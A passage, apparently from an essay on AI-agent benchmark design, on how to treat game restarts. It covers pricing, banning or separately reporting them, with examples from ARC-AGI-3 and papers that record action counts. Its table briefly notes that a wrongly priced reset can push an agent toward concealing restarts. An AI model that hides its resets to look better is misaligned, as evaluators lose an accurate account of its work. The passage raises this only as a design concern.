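| Price it | The designer can estimate its real cost | A wrong price causes recklessness, excessive caution or concealment |
| Report it separately | People disagree about whether it should count | Leaves the incentive in place during training |

A designer can combine all three. ARC-AGI-3 bans restarts of the whole game in competition and penalizes restarts of a level through the action count. Some papers also report details that the score leaves out. *VISTA* (2026) reports total actions to distinguish runs with equal scores, and *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) records how each game ended and what the model cost to run. A count of voluntary resets would distinguish runs that have both the same score and the same total. An agent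 that makes mistakes, resets and finishes a level in 34 total actions gets the same score as one that finishes in 34 without a reset, but only the first has shown that it can tell when to start again.
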